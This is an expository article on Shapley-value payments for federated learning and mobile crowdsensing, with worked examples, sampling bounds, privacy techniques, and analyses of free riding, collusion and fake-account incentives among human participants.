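# Shapley-value payments in federated learning and crowdsensing, and the difficulty of computing them privately

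## What the Shapley value is and what has to be kept private

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Crowdsensing collects measurements from many people who carry sensors, usually in their phones. In both cases an organiser ends up with something that no single participant could have produced, and somebody has to decide how to divide the reward. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together, and it gives each participant the average amount by which the result improves when that participant joins.

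The Shapley value is hard to apply because it depends on what every possible group of participants would have achieved, and the number of groups doubles with each new participant. The usual procedure also requires someone to inspect each participant's submission, and many participants agreed to take part only on the understanding that their submissions would stay private.

### Hospitals and phone users

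Suppose ten hospitals want a model that finds a lung disease on X-rays, and none of them has enough cases alone. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, treats medical records as the classic case. There may be a great many patients in total, but their records lie scattered over many health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation stand in the way of pooling them. So the hospitals leave the X-rays where they are and train the model in rounds. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

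1. The coordinator, normally a server, picks some or all of the participants, who go by the name of clients in federated learning.
2. Those clients download the current shared model.
3. Each client trains the model further on its own data and works out the resulting change, its model update.
4. The coordinator collects the updates, or only their combination.
5. The coordinator applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

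The new shared model is usually the plain average of the clients' models. If the round starts from a model M₀ and client i's local training produces a model Mᵢ, then client i's update is Uᵢ = (Mᵢ − M₀)/n, where n is the number of clients, and the new shared model is M₀ + U₁ + … + Uₙ. Clients share only these updates, not their X-rays.

Ten hospitals are an example of the cross-silo setting, in which a few organisations train a model together. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, put the number of organisations at under 100. In the cross-device setting, the clients are between a hundred and ten billion phones and other small devices, and the model's owner is a third party such as an app maker. Google improves its Gboard keyboard this way.

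The crowdsensing example is simpler because it involves no training. A city wants a noise map, so it asks people to let their phones record the sound level as they walk about. Each user sends a reading with a place and a time, and the platform combines the readings from the same spot into one estimate. The platform can quickly recompute that estimate for any subset of users. But the readings can be unreliable, because microphones differ, some people leave the phone in a coat pocket, and a few may invent numbers to collect the money.

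Equal shares are the obvious way for the organiser to pay participants at first, but they attract free riders, who take a share while contributing nothing useful. Among ten hospitals, one that sent in random numbers as its update would still collect a tenth of the reward. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) regard free riding as the main threat to the economics of federated learning, since they include in it any low-quality or redundant contribution that still earns the full benefit of the shared model.

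Many schemes measure contribution only by the size of the training data, as Zeng and colleagues note. They object that accuracy does not grow in proportion to data size, and that a large amount of bad data may not help at all. The records also stay in the hospital, so the coordinator has to rely on the hospital's own count. Two hospitals that hold copies of the same X-rays would each be paid for the same information. A small archive can also be worth more than a large one. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that contributes cases of a rare pathology. Its updates differ so much from the others that the standard defences against sabotage, which discard outliers, tend to reject them.

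How much a participant adds depends on what the others have already contributed. The fiftieth noise reading from the same street corner adds almost nothing, even if the microphone is very good.

### The formula

A coalition is any subset of the participants. A utility function v assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the worth of what it produces. For a federated model, *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) lists two possible choices of v(S): the accuracy of the model that S trains, and the negative of its loss, since a lower loss means predictions closer to the truth. Both need a test set of labelled examples on which to score the model. The marginal contribution of participant i to S is the change in utility when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

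The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and the easiest way to see which average is the one that Papadimitriou (2003), in *Economic Aspects of Information Systems*, offered to a summer-school audience. The participants arrive one at a time in random order. Pay each of them whatever their arrival adds to the worth of those already present, then average over all possible orders of arrival. With n participants there are n! orders, so

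φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders π of [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

where φᵢ is the payment to participant i and Pᵢ is the set of participants who come before i in the order π. Many orders put the same people ahead of i, in a different sequence, and they all give the same marginal contribution. If we collect them, we get the other common form:

φᵢ = Σ over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

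The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three participants, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-member coalition and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size.

Wang and colleagues trace the use of this rule for pricing personal data to Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2001), who applied it to settings such as marketing surveys and recommendation systems.

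### The four axioms

Why this average and no other? The answer is a theorem. Shapley wrote down properties that a fair division ought to have and proved that only one rule has them all. In the version that most of the data-valuation literature uses there are four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the whole, φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N), where N is the set of all participants and the empty coalition is worth nothing.
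- Symmetry: if i and j add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: if i adds nothing to any coalition, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Additivity: if the same participants produce two things with utility functions v and w, their payments for the two together are the sums of their payments for each, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

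The proof of uniqueness starts with a utility function under which a coalition is worth c if it includes every member of some fixed group T and nothing otherwise. Everyone outside T is a null player and gets nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets c/|T|. Any other utility function is a sum of functions of this kind, some with negative c, so additivity determines the payments.

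When the empty coalition has some worth, the participants divide only the improvement over it. A model that guesses among ten classes is right 10% of the time before any training, so clients who bring it to 90% have 80 percentage points to share. A null player adds nothing to any coalition, so a participant who is worth nothing alone can still be paid. Papadimitriou gives an example with three agents, A, B and C, in which B alone is worth 0 and all three together are worth 20. B adds 4 to A, 3 to C, and 4 to A and C together, so the Shapley value pays B 2.5 of the 20.

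Additivity, the axiom that people doubt, concerns adding two utility functions for the same participants. Within each function, participants' contributions can still duplicate or reinforce one another. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, seem to misread the axiom when they set it aside as having little practical relevance for federated learning. They argue that it assumes contributions are additive and independent, which model updates are not. The axiom is useful when several applications use the same data because, as Wang and colleagues point out, one can compute the shares for each application separately and sum them. By the same reasoning, one can add up values over the rounds of training, which is the idea behind the round-based Shapley value.

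The axioms don't fix v, and the choice of v largely determines who is paid more. In Papadimitriou's model of a recommendation system, people benefit from hearing of items that are new to them, and the Shapley value splits one share per item equally among the people who know it. People therefore earn more for knowing items that few others know. In his model of collaborative filtering, people take advice from those with similar tastes, and a person is paid more the more typical they are of their type. The same rule pays unusual participants well in the first model and badly in the second.

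### Three users, seven coalitions

With only three users on the noise map, the whole calculation is small enough to do by hand. Suppose they have reputations of 1, 2 and 3, a higher number meaning a more reliable user, and that a coalition is worth

v(S) = 10 × (sum of the reputations in S) / (|S| + 10)

For a large coalition this is close to ten times the average reputation. For a small one the extra 10 in the denominator lowers the worth, so adding users of the same quality increases it, but by less each time. Of the seven non-empty coalitions, users 1, 2 and 3 alone are worth 0.909, 1.818 and 2.727. Users 1 and 2 together are worth 2.5, users 1 and 3 are worth 3.333, and users 2 and 3 are worth 4.167. All three together are worth 4.615.

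Each row of the table below takes one order of arrival and gives what each user adds on arriving.

| Order of arrival | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.909 | 1.591 | 2.115 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.909 | 1.282 | 2.424 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.682 | 1.818 | 2.115 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.449 | 1.818 | 2.348 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.606 | 1.282 | 2.727 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.449 | 1.439 | 2.727 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.667 | 1.538 | 2.410 |

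In the fourth row, for instance, user 2 comes first and adds 1.818, user 3 adds 2.348, raising the total to 4.167, and user 1 adds the remaining 0.449. Every row sums to 4.615, so the row of averages does too.

If the platform instead divided 4.615 in proportion to reputation, the users would get 0.769, 1.538 and 2.308. User 1 gets less than this under the Shapley value and user 3 gets more, because the head count is in the denominator of a coalition's worth. Each newcomer raises the denominator by one regardless of reputation, which reduces the value of what the others contribute, and a user with a low reputation adds less to make up for it. Proportional sharing ignores this effect. A newcomer with a reputation below 5/12 would even lower the worth of the coalition of users 2 and 3, so the newcomer's marginal contribution would be negative. User 2 gets the same under both rules only because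 2 is the average reputation.

### Leaving one out

The leave-one-out score takes much less computation than the Shapley value because it considers only what happens when one participant leaves the full group. The score of participant i is v(N) − v(N without i). Scoring everyone takes n + 1 evaluations of the utility function, one for the full group and one with each participant removed. In the example, user 1 scores 4.615 − 4.167 = 0.449, user 2 scores 4.615 − 3.333 = 1.282, and user 3 scores 4.615 − 2.5 = 2.115.

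| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.667 | 1.538 | 2.410 | 4.615 |
| Proportional to reputation | 0.769 | 1.538 | 2.308 | 4.615 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.449 | 1.282 | 2.115 | 3.846 |

The leave-one-out scores fall short of the total by a sixth because they treat every user as the last to arrive. Here users add the least when they arrive last, so nobody gets credit for the larger gains that early arrivals make.

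Leave-one-out scores can also add up to more than the total value. Zeng and colleagues give a toy example with three participants who are worth 5, 10 and 15 alone, 30, 40 and 60 in pairs, and 100 together. The participants reinforce one another, so each adds the most when they join last. Their leave-one-out scores are 40, 60 and 70, which add up to 170, but there is only 100 to pay out. Their Shapley values are 22.5, 35 and 42.5, which add up to 100.

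Rescaling the scores to fit the budget does not fix the worst case, in which two hospitals have identical records. If either leaves, the other still supplies everything, so both score zero, and rescaling leaves them at zero, although the model would suffer badly if both left. The Shapley value pays them equally for what they jointly bring, because each hospital comes before the other in half of all orders. Zou and Ghorbani applied the same idea to individual training examples and, according to Stanford HAI, found that Shapley values measure data quality better than leaving one out does.

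### The cost

Computing the Shapley value exactly requires v(S) for every coalition, and n participants form 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. Ten hospitals form 1,024 coalitions, and twenty form 1,048,576. For the noise map, this hardly matters until the number of users grows, since each evaluation takes only a little arithmetic. For a model, computing v(S) means training a separate model from scratch on the data of S and then testing it. The Shapley value computed this way is called the retrained Shapley value, and researchers normally use it as the standard for judging faster methods. If one training run takes an hour, ten hospitals need about six weeks of computing, and twenty need about 120 years.

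Computing the Shapley value exactly generally requires the worth of every coalition. Each coalition's worth has a nonzero weight in the formula, so if v can be any function, skipping even one coalition leaves the answer undetermined. Wang and colleagues cite a 1994 result of Deng and Papadimitriou that the problem can be #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, such as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Cheng and colleagues still put the limit for exact computation at around twenty clients.

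### Estimating from random orders

Since the Shapley value is an average over orders, one can estimate it the way a pollster estimates an average over voters. Draw some orders at random, note what each participant adds in each of them, and take the mean. How many orders does this take? Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, answer with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the mean of independent draws can stray from the true mean. Let r be the range of a participant's marginal contributions, the largest possible minus the smallest. To have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

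m ≥ ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

orders. If marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 orders. The number of participants does not appear in the formula at all. The same orders can serve for everybody, and one pass through an order values all n participants.

Earlier work by Castro and colleagues used the central limit theorem instead, under which the mean of many draws follows a bell curve. Maleki and colleagues object that this holds exactly only as the number of draws goes to infinity, and that the size of the remaining error is unknown for a finite number. Hoeffding's bound holds for any number of draws but is pessimistic. If the variance σ² of the marginal contributions is known, Maleki and colleagues' other formula, σ²/(δε²), may require far fewer draws. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 80, compared with 738 from Hoeffding's bound.

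However, more than 738 orders may be needed, because that figure covers one participant at a time. Dividing δ by twenty is enough to keep the estimates for all of twenty participants within 0.05 at once, with the same confidence, and raises the number to 1,337. If a participant can also do harm, so that marginal contributions run from −1 to 1, the range doubles and the number of orders quadruples. An error of 0.05 may also be far too large. Ten clients who together raise a model's accuracy by 0.8 get 0.08 each on average, so an error of 0.05 could easily rank them wrongly. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 18,445 orders for one participant.

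Sampling saves work only when there are enough participants. With twenty, sampling 738 orders takes about 14,000 evaluations instead of a million. With ten, it takes more than 6,000 look-ups among only 1,024 coalitions, so evaluating every coalition once takes less work and gives the exact answer.

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that any approximation gives up some part of the Shapley value's fairness. Sampling orders gives up symmetry but preserves efficiency and the null-player property. In every order the marginal contributions sum to v(N), as in the rows of the table above, so their average over any sample does too, provided everybody's value comes from the same orders. A null player adds nothing in any order and still gets nothing. But of two hospitals with identical records, whichever comes first gets the credit for both, and in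 a sample of three orders one of them must come first at least twice, so they are paid unequally. Their pay is equal only on average over many samples.

### What may need hiding

So far the organiser has seen everything. In practice, somebody may want to hide any of four things, and a scheme that protects one may leave the others unprotected.

The first thing to keep private is the raw data, meaning the X-rays and the noise readings. Federated learning keeps the X-rays in the hospital by design. But crowdsensing users send their noise readings to the platform with a place and time attached, and a few weeks of readings are enough to work out where someone lives and when they are out.

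Model updates also need to be kept private, because an attacker can sometimes recover training data from them. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues mention one such attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, and add that privacy law often forbids showing individual updates to others. Computing the Shapley value can reveal an update even to a coordinator that sees only the combined models of coalitions. To find hospital 4's marginal contribution within a round, the coordinator needs the model with hospital 4 and the model without it. If updates are combined by simple addition, the difference between the two models is hospital 4's update.

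The test set may also need to be kept private. Cheng and colleagues assume that the server holds a trusted and representative test set. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues make a similar assumption, and suggest that the clients could build one from synthetic examples. For the hospitals, a representative test set would consist of labelled X-rays from real patients. These are as sensitive as the training data, and whoever supplies them has to share the X-rays themselves rather than a model update. Hiding the test set also keeps clients from training on its examples to raise their own scores.

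The scores themselves are the last thing that has to be kept private. A hospital's rivals can learn something about its data if its score is low, and Wang and colleagues have in mind cases such as reinsurance, where the participants may be business competitors. One participant's score also reveals information about the others. Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022) make this point about individual data points in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*. The value of one data point depends on all the rest, so answering a question about one risks the privacy of every other.

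In the three-user example, user 1 can work out user 3's reputation from their own payment if they know the payment rule and user 2's reputation. With the reputations of users 1 and 2 fixed and user 3's reputation written as x, user 1's Shapley value is about 0.7692 − 0.0340x. If user 1 receives 0.667, solving for x gives 3.

### Four tools for hiding them

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. In the common design, every pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

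Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result. Computing on encrypted numbers is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. Operations other than addition and multiplication, such as picking the class with the highest score, need an approximation or a workaround.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. To share 37 between two servers, its owner draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and gives it to one server. The other server gets 56, because 81 + 56 = 137, which leaves 37 after dropping the hundreds. The servers can add two shared numbers by each adding the parts it holds, but they must exchange messages to multiply them.

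Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of outputs may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual method is to add random noise to the answer, with a scale proportional to the most that one record could change the answer, divided by ε.

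The first three tools protect the inputs to a computation but do not limit what the result reveals. Even if the platform had computed the three users' payments under perfect encryption, user 1 would still receive 0.667 and could solve for user 3's reputation. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals, but it does not by itself stop the party that adds the noise from seeing the inputs.

Each tool also interferes with computing the Shapley value. With secure aggregation, the server can evaluate only two of the 1,024 coalitions that ten hospitals can form, the empty one and the full one. Encryption and secret sharing leave all the coalitions available in principle, but they multiply the computation needed for each evaluation, and there are already too many evaluations. Differential privacy conflicts with the purpose of the Shapley value. Watson and colleagues point out that private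 training methods work by masking the difference that a single data point makes, which is what a marginal contribution measures. The conflict is milder for a hospital with thousands of patients, provided that the guarantee covers each patient and not the hospital as a whole.

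## Paying phone users for noise measurements

In the three-user noise map, the reputations and the worth of each coalition were given. A real platform has only the readings, with no second instrument on each street corner to check them against. Yang, Wu and colleagues developed a method for computing Shapley payments from raw readings in *Good Work Deserves Good Pay* (2015) and extended it in *On Designing Data Quality-Aware Truth Estimation and Surplus Sharing Method* (2017). The three-user example uses their formula for a coalition's worth.

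Most earlier schemes ran a reverse auction, in which users name a price and the platform hires some of them. Yang and colleagues object that nobody can quantify the battery charge and time that a reading uses. A bid also gives no information about data quality, so a user can win the auction and then make no effort. Yang and colleagues wanted the payment to depend on the data instead.

In their scheme, a task covers one area, such as a park, over a series of time slots. Users send a reading in each slot and receive a payment for it.

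### Scoring readings without knowing the truth

The scheme rests on the assumption that most users send reliable data. The platform looks for the centre of the readings, which is the value w that minimises the sum of qᵢ × (distance from w to reading i)², where qᵢ is the quality score of user i's reading. For plain numbers such as decibels, w is the weighted average of the readings. The scores are unknown at first, but the platform can start with equal ones, find w, and measure each reading's squared distance dᵢ from it. The new scores are

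qᵢ = [ 1 / (dᵢ/λ + ε) ] / Σⱼ [ 1 / (dⱼ/λ + ε) ]

where λ is the sum of all the squared distances and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Readings near the centre get high scores. These scores give a new centre, which gives new scores, and the platform repeats the two steps until the scores hardly change.

Suppose five phones in the park report 60, 61, 62, 63 and 45 decibels, and the last one is in a coat pocket. The plain average is 58.2. With ε = 0.1, the first reweighting pass cuts the pocketed phone's weight from 20% to 4% and raises the weighted average to 60.6. After two more passes, the weighted average is 61.1 and the pocketed phone's weight is 2.4%.

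One slot gives little information about a user, so the platform also keeps a reputation for each user that sums up their quality scores over all the slots so far. A user with a high reputation is more likely to have sent an accurate reading in the current slot. The platform then labels users in that slot as anomalous if their readings are outliers, far from the group's consensus, and as normal otherwise. It drops the anomalous readings and uses the remaining users' reputations to combine their readings into a noise level.

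### From reputation to payment

Yang and colleagues call the money to be divided the surplus. It is the platform's profit from the task, and they assume that it is proportional to how credible the result is. For a coalition S of normal users,

v(S) = V × g(|S|) × (average reputation in S), with g(n) = n/(n + n₀)

V converts credibility into money. The constant n₀ determines how quickly the benefit of adding users shrinks, since g reaches one half when there are n₀ users. The three-user example used V = 10 and n₀ = 10.

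They require three things of the payments:

- The payments add up to the whole surplus.
- Outliers get nothing, and every normal user gets something.
- A user with a higher reputation earns more.

Equal shares ignore reputation. Paying each user what they would be worth alone rewards reputation but costs more than the surplus. In the three-user example, the stand-alone values sum to 5.455, but the surplus is only 4.615. The overspend grows with the group. With ten users and n₀ = 10, the platform would owe 1.8 times the surplus. Yang and colleagues therefore pay each normal user the Shapley value, which the platform re-estimates in every slot from random orders of arrival.

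With this particular surplus function, though, the platform doesn't need to sample. A coalition's worth is the sum of its members' reputations multiplied by V/(|S| + n₀). As in the three-user example, newcomers add their own reputation to the sum but dilute what the others contribute. Both effects depend on how many people have already arrived, and a user is equally likely to be in any position. Averaging over the positions gives the exact Shapley value:

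φᵢ = (v(N)/n) × [ rᵢ + c × (rᵢ − 1) ]

c = (n + n₀)/(n − 1) × [ 1/(n₀ + 1) + 1/(n₀ + 2) + … + 1/(n₀ + n) − n/(n + n₀) ]

Here rᵢ is user i's reputation divided by the group's average. The formula divides the surplus in proportion to reputation, then uses the term in c to give a bonus to users above the average and make a deduction for those below it. For the three users, c is 0.133, and the formula gives 0.667, 1.538 and 2.410, matching the table of arrival orders. For 200 users, who can form more than 10⁶⁰ coalitions, the formula takes a few hundred additions.

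*CIM-LP* (Mu and Ma, 2025) uses the proportional rule, splitting a fixed reward in proportion to each participant's credibility multiplied by the time spent sensing. The table compares this rule with the Shapley value for users who all sense for the same time. Each entry is the payment as a multiple of the average payment, with n₀ = 10.

| Reputation relative to average | Proportional | Shapley, 10 users | Shapley, 200 users |
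|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.58 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 2.58 |

The negative number in the last column is a problem because the scheme is supposed to pay normal users something. When 200 people are already measuring, one more hardly changes g, but a poor reputation still lowers the average. With n₀ = 10, the Shapley value in a group of 200 is negative for anyone whose reputation is below 68% of the average. In a group of ten, the threshold is 27%. The outlier test doesn't prevent this, since a user can send a normal reading today and still have a bad record from last week.

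The platform could pay such users nothing, but total payments would then exceed the surplus unless it paid everybody else less. It could also choose a larger n₀, which lowers the threshold to 28% with 200 users and n₀ = 200. But n₀ is supposed to describe how the value of the noise map grows with the number of users, and the true n₀ need not keep the payments positive.

### Ten tablets and a decibel meter

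To test the method, Yang and colleagues collected over 450,000 noise readings from ten tablets over 750 one-minute slots. They covered some of the tablets and left others exposed, so they knew which ones should score badly, and they measured the true noise level with a decibel meter. They conclude that the method estimated quality and shared the surplus well. The 2017 version adds a simulation with 200 users.

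The meter is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion because it is independent of the tablets. It cannot confirm the second half, because the payments follow from the surplus function, and nobody measured how much more a map made by ten tablets is worth than one made by seven. The experiment can check whether the covered tablets earn less than the exposed ones, but they would also earn less under proportional sharing.

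The tablet experiment also had no dishonest participants. A covered microphone is a fair stand-in for a phone in a pocket, but not for a user who changes their behaviour to get paid more. The simulation has far more users, but they too behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

### When the majority is wrong

The quality score measures how closely a user agrees with the others, so it depends on the others reporting accurately. Suppose two phones correctly report 60 and 62 decibels, while three users collude to send false readings of 45, 46 and 47. The same calculation now settles at 47.7 and gives the two honest phones a combined weight of 11%. Their reputations fall, and an outlier test may exclude them from payment, while the three colluding users build up good reputations.

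Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Enhance the Quality of Mobile Crowdsensing Data Without Ground Truth?*, assume that at most half of the users are malicious. They say that most existing methods of judging data quality stop working beyond that point.

An honest user in an unusual spot is underpaid even when everyone else is honest. The phone that reported 45 decibels might have been the only one behind a thick wall rather than in a pocket, and its score would still have been 2.4%. Losing that reading would hurt the noise map most, because the other four already agree about the rest of the park. Smaller areas would help, but each would have fewer users, and two or three readings hardly provide a majority to compare with. Users who add random noise to their own readings for privacy are scored the same way as users with a bad microphone.

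If all the readings are wrong in the same way, the scores don't change. The quality scores in a slot always sum to 1, so they only rank the users against each other. Ten phones of the same model that all read 5 decibels too low would have the same scores as ten accurate ones.

Li and colleagues try to depend less on the crowd by training a neural network on past readings from all the regions of a city to predict what each region should report next. A user who disagrees with the neighbours but fits the history of the place then has some supporting evidence. Predictions fail when something unexpected happens, such as a concert in the park, so the platform doesn't compare readings with the forecasts directly. It uses the forecasts to learn how readings from different places and times are related, because these relationships are more stable, and judges each reading by the related ones and its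 sender's reputation. This gives the platform more evidence where readings are sparse, but it still needs an honest majority, and the past readings came from the same kind of users.

### Replacing the assumed surplus

The later schemes that keep the Shapley value mostly change how a coalition's worth is defined. In *Optimizing Collaborative Crowdsensing* (2024), which deals with teams, a coalition's worth combines its members' reputations with how well they collaborate. A member's reputation depends partly on the quality of their own work, and partly on how important they are in the team's network and how similar they are to the people they interact with. Two people who send identical readings can therefore be paid differently because of whom they work with. The scheme stores the reputations on a blockchain, where a program calculates the payments, which makes the record hard to tamper with.

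In MARCS, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop reputation and pay for coverage. Users' phones collect data as they go about their normal day, and the platform needs readings from the whole city, with extra ones from certain hotspots. In each time slot, the platform compares the coverage with and without each user's route and uses the comparison to set that user's activity factor. A coalition's value is the sum of its members' data, each multiplied by the member's factor, and each user is paid their Shapley value. This partly solves the problem of the user in an unusual spot, who now earns more for being where nobody else goes.

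Wang, Wang and colleagues also let the users respond to the payments. Each simulated user is a learning program that decides how much effort to make in the next slot, weighing the burden of that effort against a payment that also depends on what the others do. During training, the part of the program that evaluates each decision has access to everybody's actions. Afterwards, each user decides using only its own history.

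The simulation uses real routes from GeoLife, a collection of trajectories from 182 people. It covers part of Beijing's Haidian District, divided into 400 cells with 20 hotspots. With 10 to 40 users at a time, total user income was about 35% higher than with the best of three other decision methods and about double that with the worst. The platform's benefit also rose.

These gains are not evidence for the Shapley value, because the comparison is between ways of choosing effort, not ways of paying for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the shared training. Their data are also simpler than noise readings. In their setup, the amount of data a user reports is proportional to effort and nobody lies about it, so MARCS has no counterpart to the quality score and the outlier test. A user who walked through the hotspots and sent invented readings would be well paid.

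Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026), in *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, don't use the Shapley value, which they consider infeasible for real-time payments. They study networks of privately owned weather stations, whose data have an obvious use in forecasting. In recent AI weather models, one backward pass shows how strongly a forecast, such as tomorrow's for Zurich, responds to a small change in the input at each place. Of the scores that also account for the size of a reading, the one needing the least computation multiplies this sensitivity by how far the reading is from the long-term average. Each station's payment is proportional to the size of its score, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of stations.

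To test how fair the payments were, the study measured what each place contributes to the forecast. It disturbed the model's input around each of 468 points across Europe, one at a time, and recorded how much the forecast error changed. By this measure, payments based on sensitivity gave 33–36% of the budget to the wrong stations, compared with 47–55% for payments based on distance from the forecast's target and 61–72% for equal payments. This measure is an improvement on a surplus function that nobody has measured, but it changes one point at a time, as the leave-one-out score does, and so misses overlap between neighbours. In one of the two weather models, disturbing several points together had only 75–80% of the total effect of disturbing them separately. The inputs were also a finished weather map on a regular grid, so the test doesn't show how much a single station changes that map.

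Payments based on usefulness can be very unequal. With a budget of $10,000 a month, the most important station would earn about $1,400 and the median one $7.88. These payments also don't stop people from making up data. A fake station that always reports the long-term average for its location would get 86–94% of an honest station's score. Yang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because a user who leaves the microphone off and sends the park's usual noise level will mostly report values close to the centre.

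Ballandies and colleagues suggest requiring deposits that cheats would lose, or proof of identity. WeatherXM, a network of thousands of weather stations, makes fakes expensive by requiring approved hardware that costs about $300–500. It pays station owners daily for data quality and uptime. Ballandies and colleagues know of no working network that pays according to what the data add to a forecast.

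### Hiding the readings from the platform

In Yang and colleagues' scheme the platform sees every user's readings, and in MARCS it also gets their routes. Scoring quality doesn't require this access. *TD-RCRF* (2026) describes a system in which users secret-share their readings between two servers. Together the servers run a calculation much like the one for the five phones. They compute a weighted average, reweight each user by distance from it, and repeat until the average settles. Neither server sees a reading, a weight or the result.

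The weights involve division and logarithms, which are hard to compute from parts that add up to a secret, so the servers convert these into parts that multiply to the secret. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each server can work on its own part. Users also prove that their reputation is high enough for the task without revealing it. All this holds only if the two servers don't collude. The system also needs a trusted authority, such as a government agency, to issue and update the reputations. The customer who ordered the measurements assesses the quality of each user's data and reports it to that authority.

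*TD-RCRF* does not pay anyone. With Yang and colleagues' surplus function, payments would be easy to compute. The exact formula multiplies reputations by publicly known numbers and adds the results, which two servers can do without exchanging messages when each holds one share of every reputation. With a surplus function like the one in MARCS, the servers would have to multiply hidden numbers together for one coalition after another.

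The payment would still reveal some information, as it did in the three-user example. But users can work out only the sum of everyone else's reputations, which reveals little about any one person in a group of 200.

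## Paying crowd workers for effort and for recruiting others

Crowd workers choose whether to join, how much effort to make and whether to tell their friends about the job. A payment rule can divide the reward fairly and still give them a reason to stay away, make little effort or not tell anyone. Yang and colleagues' experiment used tablets that were already in the park, so it did not involve these choices.

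### Inviting a competitor

A company collecting photos for a dataset can reach only its own contacts, so it wants them to pass the request on. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) shows that Shapley-value payments discourage this. In the simplest case, worker 1 and a friend, worker 2, have the same set of photos, worth v. If worker 1 doesn't invite worker 2, worker 1 gets v. If both submit, the photos are still worth only v, and the Shapley value gives each worker v/2. Worker 1 also loses pay, but less, if the sets overlap only partly.

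Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the layered Shapley value, depends on how far each worker is from the requester. The requester's own contacts form layer 1, the people they invite form layer 2, and so on. The payment is still an average over orders of arrival, but it uses only the orders in which each layer arrives after all the earlier ones. For worker i in a layer of m workers, with B standing for everyone in the earlier layers,

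φ̂ᵢ = Σ over all groups S from i's layer without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(B ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(B ∪ S) ]

Worker 1 now always arrives first and keeps v, and worker 2 gets 0.

The layered values still add up to v(N). Workers in the same layer who add the same amount get the same pay, and a worker who adds nothing to the earlier layers or to any group in their own layer gets nothing. The payment is also still additive, because it is an average of marginal contributions. But the rule is not symmetric between layers. Worker 2 supplied the same photos as worker 1 yet gets nothing, only because worker 2 heard about the job from a friend instead of the requester.

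As Zhao (2021) points out in *Mechanism Design Powered by Social Interactions*, worker 1 no longer loses by inviting the friend, but doesn't gain either. The full scheme therefore adds a referral payment. Suppose the requester knows only A, A invites B, and B invites C, who has photos worth 8 that nobody else has. At the most generous settings, C gets 4, A gets 2 and B gets 1. The referral payment halves with each step away from the requester, so B earns less than A even though B invited C. Total payments never exceed the value of the data, but nobody gets more than half of their layered Shapley value for their own photos.

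Referral payments also give workers a reason to create fake accounts. If A had the photos worth 8, A would get 4 for submitting them honestly. If A instead invented a friend and submitted the photos under the friend's name, A would get 4 for the photos and 2 for the referral. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The permission Shapley value in *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) always pays out the whole value, whereas the layered scheme can leave part of it with the requester. Under this rule, a person adds to a coalition only if it also includes everyone on the chain of invitations leading to that person. Worker 1 still keeps v when the friend has the same photos. If the friend has something new, the two split its value equally, even if worker 1 has no photos. Zhang and Zhao prove that inviting everyone you know is the best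 choice whatever the others do, as long as extra people never lower a coalition's worth.

The best-known recruitment scheme is a special case of a weighted version of this rule. A team from MIT used it in 2009 to win a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to find ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the country. According to Zhao, the team attracted more than 5,000 participants by rewarding the people who found balloons and everyone in the chain of invitations that led to them. Participants could exploit that scheme too by creating fake accounts.

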